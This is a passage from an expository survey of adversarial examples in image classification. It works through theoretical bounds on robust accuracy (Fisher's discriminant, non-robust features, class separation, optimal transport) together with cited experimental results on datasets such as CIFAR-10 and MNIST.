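The digits also show how easily errors weaken the theorem. M is 1 for these images, so a 7.0% error rate adds 0.14 to the limit, as much as the class averages contribute. The margins come from the training images, where the error rate was 4.8%. That makes the limit 0.14 + 0.096, or about 0.24, which is three times the measured margin of 0.08. If the classifier has a constant term, the limit rises to 0.33. For the photographs, even the smaller correction for errors is 0.29, while the averages contribute 0.06, and the total is almost nine times the measured margin.

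These corrections are so large because the theorem allows every misclassified image to lie as far from the boundary as an image can. Misclassified images more plausibly lie close to it. If they are no farther away than images in general, the digit limit is 0.14/(1 − 2 × 0.048), or about 0.155, and the photograph limit is about 0.085. Both measured margins are then roughly half their limits.

The exact form of the calculation explains why the average margin on digits is only about half the limit. If the two digits are about equally common, the weight vector must be at an angle of a little under 60 degrees to the line joining the class averages. A classifier whose weight vector pointed straight along that line would have a larger average margin on the images it labelled correctly, but the theorem does not determine how many errors it would make.

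An upper limit on the average margin also limits robust accuracy. If the average margin is at most 0.1, no more than half of the inputs can have a margin above 0.2, so robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2 cannot exceed 50%. However, a large average margin does not guarantee high robust accuracy. If half of the inputs lie 0.01 from the boundary and the rest lie 1.99 from it, the average margin is 1, but an attacker with a radius of 0.02 succeeds on half of the inputs.

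The most important restriction is that the theorem limits a family of classifiers, not the task. Image classes often have similar averages because objects appear in many positions and shapes, which blur together when averaged. People can still tell the objects apart, and so can a nonlinear classifier. In the journal version of the paper, Fawzi and colleagues add that engineers usually apply linear classifiers to computed features rather than directly to pixels. The theorem then holds in feature space, but the limit is hard to translate into a distance between images.

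### Are flexible classifiers more robust?

Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. In the journal version, they are more careful: they infer from the larger limit for quadratic classifiers that robust classifiers probably exist in flexible families, and warn that the theorems do not imply that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one.

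Their own tests on neural networks gave mixed results. They compared convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, stopping training early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. A second layer clearly increased the average margin, but a third added little, and widening a one-layer network had almost no effect. Changes with a norm of about 0.3% of the image's norm could fool both VGG-16 and VGG-19, two much deeper networks trained on ImageNet. The linear classifier for aeroplanes and cars needed changes of 4%, but it only had to separate two classes. In their 2017 review, *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard called the relation between a network's flexibility and its robustness an open problem.

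Flexibility can mean either that a classifier is nonlinear or that it is weakly regularised. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) separates the two in an experiment on handwritten 8s and 9s. For each of several learning algorithms, it compares a strongly regularised model with a weakly regularised one of similar accuracy. Nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones, as Fawzi and colleagues would expect, but within every algorithm the weakly regularised model was more vulnerable. The same pattern appeared in a test on Android malware. Neither class distance nor the distance between class averages can explain the effect of regularisation, since both distances are the same for the two models.

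The same experiment included random forests, which combine many decision trees and are far from linear. One tree labelled a digit an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 and changed the tree's answer. A tree's thresholds come from values in the training data. If a pixel is mostly black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can fall right next to black or white, even though the gap between the classes is almost the full brightness range.

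Results from much larger networks do not establish that flexibility makes a classifier robust. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a standard WideResNet-28-10, a deep and wide image network, on CIFAR-10. It labelled 94.78% of the clean images correctly, but none after an attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. But that figure averages over random perturbations, masks, and corrupted or restyled images, which are mostly much milder than a worst-case attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the benefit of size as weak. Adversarial training makes this benefit clearer,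 though mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

The weaker claim that robustness requires flexibility has better support. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks on which a simple classifier is accurate even under random noise, but only a more complex one withstands an attack. In some of these tasks, the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) measures complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Fitting n training points in d dimensions robustly requires a VC dimension that grows at least in proportion to nd, while growth in proportion to n log n is enough for an ordinary fit. Mądry and colleagues saw a practical consequence when a small network they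 trained on attacked images gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make the same network accurate.

Ordinary training may leave much of a network's flexibility unused. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compares three small networks with a rule that gives each point the label of its nearest training point. The nearest-neighbour rule had a more complicated boundary and was much more robust. All three networks, including a wider one and a deeper one, learned boundaries too simple to stay far from the data.

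## Features that separate the classes reliably but by little

Fawzi and colleagues' robustness limit for linear classifiers depends on the distance between the class averages, but accuracy also depends on how much each class spreads around its average. If the averages are 0.1 apart, they are almost useless for classification when the inputs scatter by 1 around them, but allow near-perfect classification when the inputs scatter by only 0.005. Because ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, it can produce a classifier that relies on a narrow gap with very little scatter rather than a wide gap with a lot of it. If the narrow gap is 0.1, an attacker who can move inputs by that amount can shift them from one class's average to the other's.

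### Fisher's discriminant ignores the size of the gap

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the class averages. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature within a class and the covariances between features. Along a direction w of length 1, the averages lie w·(μ₊ − μ₋) apart and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw. Fisher's discriminant maximises

(w·(μ₊ − μ₋))² / (wᵀΣw),

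and the solution is w proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). When the features are uncorrelated, the weight of each one is the difference between its averages divided by its variance.

Multiplying a feature by 100 multiplies both its gap and its spread by 100, so their ratio stays the same. The feature's weight shrinks to compensate, and every prediction is unchanged. Fisher's discriminant therefore does not depend on the absolute size of the gap, whereas the attacker's radius is an absolute length. In the four-point example, the classes have no horizontal spread, so any horizontal gap, however small, gives an infinite ratio. Fisher's discriminant is thus the horizontal axis, where the averages are 0.2 apart, even though they are 11 apart on the vertical axis.

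### Robust accuracy for Gaussian classes

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier without a constant term is right when y·(w·x) is positive, where y is the true label, +1 or −1. This quantity has a Gaussian distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). By the distance formula, the worst ℓ2 attack of radius ε lowers it by ε‖w‖. The probability that it stays positive is

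robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, and Fisher's discriminant maximises it.

For example, two classes might have averages of ±1 on feature 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages of ±0.05 on an independent feature 2, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The averages are 20 times as far apart on feature 1, but relative to the standard deviation, the gap is ten times as large on feature 2. Fisher's discriminant gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 0.05/0.005² = 2,000. The resulting classifier makes fewer than one error in 10²³ inputs.

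At ε = 0.1, the classifier's robust accuracy is practically zero. The attacker uses almost the whole budget to move feature 2 from the average of one class to the average of the other. A classifier that uses only feature 1 is 84.1% accurate without an attack and 81.6% accurate with one.

Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best linear classifier for a given radius. Its weights are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that grows with ε. This is Fisher's rule with λ added to the variance of every feature. At ε = 0.1, λ is about 0.095, which is small compared with feature 1's variance of 1 but nearly 4,000 times feature 2's variance of 0.000025. The weight of feature 2 falls from 2,000 to 0.58.

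| Classifier | Weights | No attack | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher's discriminant | 1 and 2,000 | ~100% | 98.2% | 54.0% | ~0% |
| Feature 1 only | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 83.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Best at ε = 0.1 | 1 and 0.58 | 84.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 81.9% |

Fisher's discriminant is still by far the best of the three against an attacker with a radius of 0.04. Its accuracy collapses as the radius grows from about 0.04 to 0.06, because nearly all inputs have a margin close to 0.05. How much relying on a narrow feature reduces accuracy under attack therefore depends on the radius.

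*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) credits earlier work with a proof that linear classifiers are optimal under attack for balanced Gaussian classes with a common covariance. So 81.9% is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier, however flexible, can reach on this task at ε = 0.1, and a designer has to choose between that and near-perfect accuracy on unattacked inputs.

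### Equal spread removes the conflict

If every feature has the same variance, adding λ to all of them leaves the direction unchanged. Fisher's discriminant then points from one class average to the other, which is also the most robust direction. Dobriban and colleagues prove a more general result for classes with averages ±μ, a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and any class proportions. If π is the share of the positive class and ε is less than ‖μ‖, an optimal classifier under ℓ2 attack is the sign of

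(1 − ε/‖μ‖) μ·x − q/2, with q = ln((1 − π)/π).

The first step of the proof is to replace any classifier with a linear one that does at least as well, both with and without an attack. This is possible because, among regions of equal Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε on all sides. The second step is to choose the threshold. An attack of size ε has the same effect as moving both class averages ε closer to the threshold, so the problem reduces to ordinary classification with class averages that are closer together, which Fisher's discriminant solves.

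For balanced classes q is zero, and the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one. With unequal classes the two differ, because the robust threshold lies farther towards the rarer class. In Dobriban and colleagues' example, μ has length 1, the positive class makes up 20% of the data, and ε is 0.5. The best ordinary threshold is 0.69 and the best robust one is 1.39. Moving from the first to the second lowers ordinary accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. Always predicting the larger class would give 80% accuracy even under attack, slightly more than the best ordinary classifier's 79.2%.

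For three Gaussian classes in a row, Dobriban and colleagues find that a slight change in the class proportions can make the optimal robust thresholds jump from leaving a wide region for the middle class to leaving none. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε can push it out of any region narrower than 2ε, so such a region adds nothing to robust accuracy. A robust classifier may therefore have to stop predicting a class that lies too close to its neighbours.

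They also find that, for features with equal variance, the best linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from the size of each coordinate of μ and gives no weight to any coordinate smaller than ε. It therefore ignores features whose class means are less than 2ε apart, however many there are and however accurate they are together.

### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which a classifier must rely on features of this kind to be highly accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

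With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. Their average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sign of the average then matches the label only 0.13% of the time, although no feature has moved by more than 6% of its standard deviation.

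Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the features avoids this. Any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of at least 2η. With p = 0.95, an ordinary accuracy of 99% implies a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% implies at most 76%.

The bound follows from comparing attacked inputs of one class with clean inputs of the other. After the attack, the weak features of a positive input have the same distribution as in the negative class. Only the first feature still differs, and it equals +1 in a share p of the attacked positives and a share 1 − p of the clean negatives. Any combination of feature values is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times as common among the attacked positives as among the clean negatives, which is 19 times for p = 0.95. At that value of p, a classifier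 that mislabels 1% of the clean negatives can correctly label at most 19% of the attacked positives.

The bound is tight. When δ = 1 − p it equals p, and a classifier that uses only the first feature has accuracy p with or without the attack. Ordinary training does not produce this classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine trained on the ordinary loss has accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1% when η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Training on the adversarial loss instead makes both accuracies equal to p, at any attack radius below 1.

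The choice of norm decides which features in this task are fragile. A change of 0.06 in each of 10,000 features has an ℓ2 length of 6. Along the direction that weights the weak features equally, the class means are at ±3, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. These means are farther apart than the two values of the first feature. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 1.1 can always flip the first feature, which was supposed to be robust, but the classifier that averages the weak features is still 97.1% accurate under the same attack.

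The theorem also depends on overlapping classes. A Gaussian feature can take any value in either class, and the first feature is wrong with probability 1 − p, so identical inputs can have different labels and no classifier is perfect. If p were 1, the first feature alone would give a perfect classifier that withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. Critics reply that real image classes are r-separated, meaning that they keep a minimum distance from each other, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist. Tsipras and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that even where such a classifier exists, ordinary training may still produce one that relies on brittle features, and a robustly trained model that cannot use those features may be less accurate.

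The same pattern appeared in milder form on handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. With few training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on digits, but with the full training sets it reduced that accuracy.

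### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain many patterns that separate the classes reliably but by little, and that networks are vulnerable because they learn these patterns. The paper defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x), where y is the label of input x, coded as +1 or −1. A feature is *robustly useful* if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A *useful, non-robust feature* predicts the label on clean inputs but not under attack.

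By these definitions, feature 1 in the two-feature example has a usefulness of 0.71, which falls to 0.64 under an attack of 0.1. The same attack reduces feature 2's usefulness from 0.995 to −0.995. A training procedure that selects features by usefulness alone will choose feature 2 over feature 1.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse the task of separating two Gaussian classes, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The natural unit for the data is the standard deviation. In the two-feature example, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in feature 1 and 20 standard deviations in feature 2, but the attacker's Euclidean distance counts both changes equally. In the Gaussian model, robust training learns a combination of the two geometries, much as Σ + λI combines the covariance of the data with Euclidean distance. The model also explains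 why adversarial perturbations look strange, since the gradient of an ordinary classifier can point well away from the line joining the class means. In the two-feature example, the angle between Fisher's discriminant and that line is 87 degrees.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested the idea on photographs by building new training sets from old ones. The first set was meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses. For each training image, the researchers took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented both in nearly the same way in its last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the label of the original training image. Another network, trained on these adjusted images in the ordinary way, had good accuracy on the original test images and withstood attacks on many of them. When they repeated the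 procedure using an ordinary network to adjust the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method was the same both times, so the difference in robustness must come from the images.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each image, added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures, and it had good accuracy on ordinary images with correct labels.

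In one version they chose the target classes at random, so the visible content had no relation to the new labels. In the other they used a fixed rule, for example relabelling every dog as a cat. The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible content would call every dog in the test set a cat. To label the dogs correctly, a network has to learn the faint patterns in the perturbations and apply them to clean images. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images and predict their class.

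This would explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) regards this as the first real explanation of such transfer. It also notes that in the first experiment, removing the non-robust features made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images.

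*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as the features of natural images, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another.

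### Attacks that use no such feature

The relabelling experiment proves that some adversarial perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not that all of them do. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran built some that do not. He searched for changes that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When he relabelled the resulting images and trained a new network on them, it learned nothing that carried over to ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample, but reply that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use.

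It was still unclear how common each kind of attack is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated this by testing whether a perturbation also changes the output of other networks. For each network under attack, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs on the original image and on the attacked one, then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, between the two averages. They then divided the result by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved.

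A score of 1 means the original and attacked images differ as much to the other networks as two real images from the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of a single network, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*. To support this reading, they applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary attacked images kept the attacker's label in 95% of cases, while images attacked by Nakkiran's method went back to their true label in 86%.

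The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. Each cell contains the robust accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1.

| ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary network | Trained on "robust" images | Adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 66.5% (64.3%) | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% (39.6%) | 42.2% (40.3%) | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% (14.5%) | 9.3% (30.9%) | 78.8% (42.8%) |
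| 8/255 | 0.7% (0.2%) | 2.0% (9.6%) | 61.6% (36.6%) |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest radius, 1/255, are bugs, and almost none are at the usual radius of 8/255. Bugs may still exist at 8/255, because the attack uses the full allowed change to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong label. It may therefore alter predictive patterns even where a smaller, bug-like change had already flipped the label. Input margins depend on the smallest successful change, and the results at 1/255 suggest that bugs determine many of the smallest margins. On average, an attacker needs an ℓ∞ change of 0.013 (about 3/255) to alter the predictive patterns that an ordinary network uses, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for an adversarially trained one.

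Adversarial training protects against both weaknesses, while *sharpness-aware minimisation* reduces only the bugs. The latter trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. At a radius of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. The features became no more robust, since the change needed to alter predictive patterns stayed at 0.013.

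The middle column of the table shows a limit of Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment. A network trained on the "robust" images does far better than an ordinary one at 3/255, but at 8/255 it keeps only 2.0% of its predictions, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* took this difference as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 are bugs. When they repeated the image construction with the network trained on "robust" images, the results looked like those made from an ordinary network. They conclude that non-robust features had survived in the supposedly robust images and that the network had learned them again.

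All of this assumes that whatever fools the other four networks is a property of the data. The four have the same architecture and training procedure as the network under attack, so they could share a weakness unrelated to the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum.

### When the change alters the class itself

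After an attack changes a predictive feature, the classifier's new answer may still be correct. In the two-feature example, an attack can turn a typical positive input, (1, 0.05), into (1, −0.05). Among unattacked inputs, a point with these values belongs to the negative class with odds of about 10⁸⁶ to 1, so negative is the right prediction from the data. It is an error only if something other than feature 2 determines the true label, such as a person's judgement or the object in front of the camera. Ilyas and colleagues accept this consequence and describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon.

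Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, object that the usual definition of an adversarial example counts genuine changes of class as attacks. They study balanced Gaussian classes with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and averages 2‖μ‖ apart. The classes differ only along the line between their averages, which the paper calls the signal direction. Moving every negative input by 2‖μ‖ along this line turns the negative class into an exact copy of the positive one, so no classifier can defend against it. Shi and Ding therefore define a *strong-adversarial example*, in which the change has length at most ε and a component of at most δ along the signal direction.

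Their illustration is a grey picture of 19 by 19 cells. The centre cell is light on average in one class and dark in the other, and the other 360 cells are noise. With σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 4, the optimal classifier uses only the centre cell and is 99.997% accurate. An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 5.7 can turn the centre cell from light to dark, which reduces robust accuracy to 4.5%. But a person who knew the rule would also say that the picture had changed class. If the attacker can change the centre cell's value by at most 1.2, the same classifier is still 99.7% accurate.

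Now suppose a classifier also gives weight to the noise. The centre cell has a weight of 1, and the other cells have equal weights with a combined length of 1, so w makes an angle of 45 degrees with the signal direction. Ordinary accuracy is still 99.8%. An attacker who moves the centre cell by 1.2 and each of the others by 0.29 stays within both limits and reduces the accuracy to 2.5%. These are errors under any definition, because the part of the picture that determines the class has barely changed. By the usual definition, the optimal classifier and the tilted one look almost equally bad.

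The two definitions also require very different distances between the classes. An optimal classifier has an error rate of about 0.1% when ‖μ‖ is 3σ. To keep that error rate under an ordinary attack, ‖μ‖ has to exceed the radius by 3σ, which means 8.7 in the grey pictures. Shi and Ding note that random noise in d dimensions has a typical length of √d·σ, and that a perturbation somewhat shorter than this is hard to notice. If the attacker's radius grows in proportion to that length, the distance between the averages has to grow with it. Under Shi and Ding's stricter definition, a robust linear classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart for ordinary classification, though training has to find the right direction.

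That direction is hard to find outside such simple models. In the grey pictures the signal is a single cell, but no one has a formula for telling whether a photograph shows a dog. Shi and Ding conclude that a learning system can be robust in their sense only if its designers build in human knowledge of the task.

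## Distance between whole classes, and what it permits

The Gaussian classes of the previous section overlap, so no classifier can label them perfectly even without an attacker. Classes of photographs may instead have empty space between them, and the class distance measures the width of that space. Every classifier is fragile on some inputs if this distance is small, while a robust classifier exists if it is large. A small gap along one direction does not show that the class distance is small.

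### The gap along one direction is only a lower bound

Let w be a vector of ℓ2 length 1, and let a and b be the closest two points of different classes. Their projections onto w differ by |w·(a − b)|, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖a − b‖, the class distance. The directional gap is the smallest such difference over all pairs of points from different classes, so it can't exceed the class distance. The same proof works in any norm if w has a dual norm of 1.

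A gap of 10 along some direction therefore proves that the classes are at least 10 apart. A gap of 0.2 only sets a minimum distance, so the classes can be much farther apart than that. In the four-point example, they are 10.002 apart.

The gap can even be zero along every direction while the classes stay well apart. For example, class A could lie on a circle of radius 1 and class B on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. On any line through the centre, A projects onto the interval from −1 to 1 and B onto the interval from −2 to 2. These intervals overlap, so no linear classifier can separate the classes. But every point of A is at least 1 from every point of B, and a classifier that thresholds distance from the centre at 1.5 has an input margin of 0.5 at every point of both classes. Fawzi and colleagues' line images, without the faint offset, are another example.

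### Two inputs that no classifier can protect

Suppose points a and b belong to different classes and lie at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so an attacker can move either one there. Any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of them. So no classifier can be right throughout both ε-balls, however flexible it is and whichever norm limits the attacker.

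A classifier can therefore be perfect under attack only if the class distance exceeds 2ε. For the four points, this rules out any radius ε of 5.001 or more. Gradient descent reaches a margin of almost exactly 5.001.

A small distance between classes makes every classifier fragile, but perhaps on only one input. The distance is the minimum over all pairs of inputs from different classes, so one mislabelled photograph can reduce it to zero. The loss of robust accuracy depends on how many inputs have a close neighbour in the other class.

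### A large enough distance guarantees a robust classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes *r-separated* if every two points from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that if classes are r-separated, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust up to radius r.

The proof constructs one. For each class i, define a score

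fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r,

and give x the label with the lowest score. A clean input has a score of 0 for its own class, because it is a point of that class, and at least 2 for every other class. If an attacker moves the input by less than r, the triangle inequality limits the change in each distance to less than r, so each score changes by less than 1. The true class still has a score below 1 and every other class a score above 1, so the label stays the same. (A move of exactly r can produce a tie, which the published theorem passes over.)

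Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, so the classifier can be accurate without using a steep function. However, computing the scores requires the locations of all the points in each class, including images that nobody has taken. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule uses only the training points, and on a finite sample the two rules differ.

### Measured distances in image datasets

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation between classes in four datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels). For each dataset they searched exhaustively for the two closest training images with different labels, and for the test image closest to a training image with a different label.

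| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Half the training distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column is the radius up to which the nearest-class rule would protect every training image. It exceeds the usual attack radius in all four datasets. For CIFAR-10, it is about 27/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

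The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few images. SVHN contains one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another image whose label is plainly wrong. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pairs of duplicates, with one copy labelled a cat and the other a dog, and two very noisy images. If the duplicates were left in, the distance between classes would be zero in both datasets, but the best possible accuracy would hardly change.

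From these measurements Yang and colleagues conclude, against Tsipras and colleagues, that image classification involves no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Another of their measurements makes the evidence look weaker. When they assigned labels at random, the distance between the closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which they take as a sign that real classes are better separated than arbitrary ones. But 0.125 is still twice the required 2ε, so the nearest-class rule would protect the training images under random labels too, although nobody could learn to predict such labels on new images. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label also hardly changed, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with the random ones. At this radius, the separation of CIFAR-10 mostly reflects how far apart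 any two photographs lie.

### Why a sample does not settle the question

The theorem concerns every image a class could contain, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Adding images can reduce the distance between the closest pair from different classes, but can't increase it. In high dimensions, a sample can look well separated even when the classes touch.

For example, suppose a dataset consists of points drawn uniformly from a cube with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. A point is labeled A if its coordinates add up to more than 1,536, and B otherwise. The classes meet along a flat boundary, so the class distance is zero. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can shift the total by about 96, or six standard deviations, which is enough to change the class of practically every point. Yet two random points almost always differ by nearly 1 in at least one coordinate.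 In a sample of 50,000 points, the closest pair would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart, so this dataset would pass the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that any close images of different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible. This is true of the test images as a fixed list, but the cube shows that it need not be true of a classifier that has to label new images.

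### Counting the close pairs

When some inputs have close neighbours in the other class, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach under attack depends on how many such pairs can be formed without using any input twice. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) calculate this error rate using optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to match one distribution to another.

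A *coupling* of two classes is a way of pairing them up. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own follows the distribution of class A and x′ that of class B. Let a pair cost 0 if its members are at most 2ε apart, and 1 otherwise. Let D be the lowest average cost that any coupling achieves. For two equally common classes,

minimum error under attack = ½(1 − D).

A small sample shows where the formula comes from. Suppose there are 100 images of each class, and we can form at most ten close pairs without using any image twice. Every classifier gets at least one image wrong in each close pair, so it makes at least ten errors in 200, or 5%. If we pair every image with one from the other class, at most ten of the 100 pairs are close. Those ten add nothing to D, so D is 0.9 and the formula also gives 5%. Some classifier makes only ten errors, because the König–Egerváry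 theorem on matchings guarantees that we can break up every close pair by deleting ten well-chosen images. The other 190 are more than 2ε from any remaining image of the opposite class, so the nearest-class rule built from them classifies them all correctly even when they are perturbed.

With ε = 0, D is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the lowest possible error without an attack.

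Pydi and Jog also show that D is zero, and no classifier does better than chance, exactly when some coupling pairs up the two classes so that no pair is more than 2ε apart. The smallest 2ε for which such a coupling exists is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Robust accuracy therefore has to fall below 100% once 2ε reaches the class distance, and it can't exceed 50% once 2ε reaches the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

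In the four-point example, these two distances are 10.002 and 11.002. A perfect classifier exists at any radius below 5.001. Between 5.001 and 5.501, only one pair is close, so the minimum error is 25%. Beyond 5.501, the minimum is 50%. At a radius of 5.4, the horizontal boundary through the origin fails on two of the four points. Moving it down by 0.5 reduces this to one point, which matches the 25% minimum.

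For Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, the best coupling under an ℓ2 attack shifts each class towards the other by ε and pairs the points that then coincide. The resulting robust accuracy, Φ((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ), matches the earlier formula. It falls smoothly from its ordinary value at ε = 0 to 50% at ε = ‖μ‖. The class distance is zero, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 2‖μ‖.

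Bhagoji and colleagues computed the minimum error for pairs of classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using 2,000 training images per class. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the minimum error stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it is zero at almost every radius below 0.5, the radius at which an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. Pydi and Jog found non-zero minimum errors in similar calculations on four datasets, but Yang and colleagues, who cite both papers, note that the minimum is zero at the radii researchers usually test.

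These values have the same weakness as the separation measurements. A small sample contains few close pairs, so the calculated minimum error tends to be too low. For points from the cube, the calculation would give zero on any realistic sample, while the true minimum is close to 50%. A positive value is therefore more informative than a zero.

### Theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable

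The cube example is one of several results that seem to contradict Yang and colleagues. These results rely on *concentration of measure*, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any region that fills a substantial fraction of the space.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give a version with explicit numbers. If a region fills a share p of the unit cube, where p is at least half, then the share of the cube within an ℓ2 distance ε of that region is at least

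Φ(ε√(2π) + Φ⁻¹(p)).

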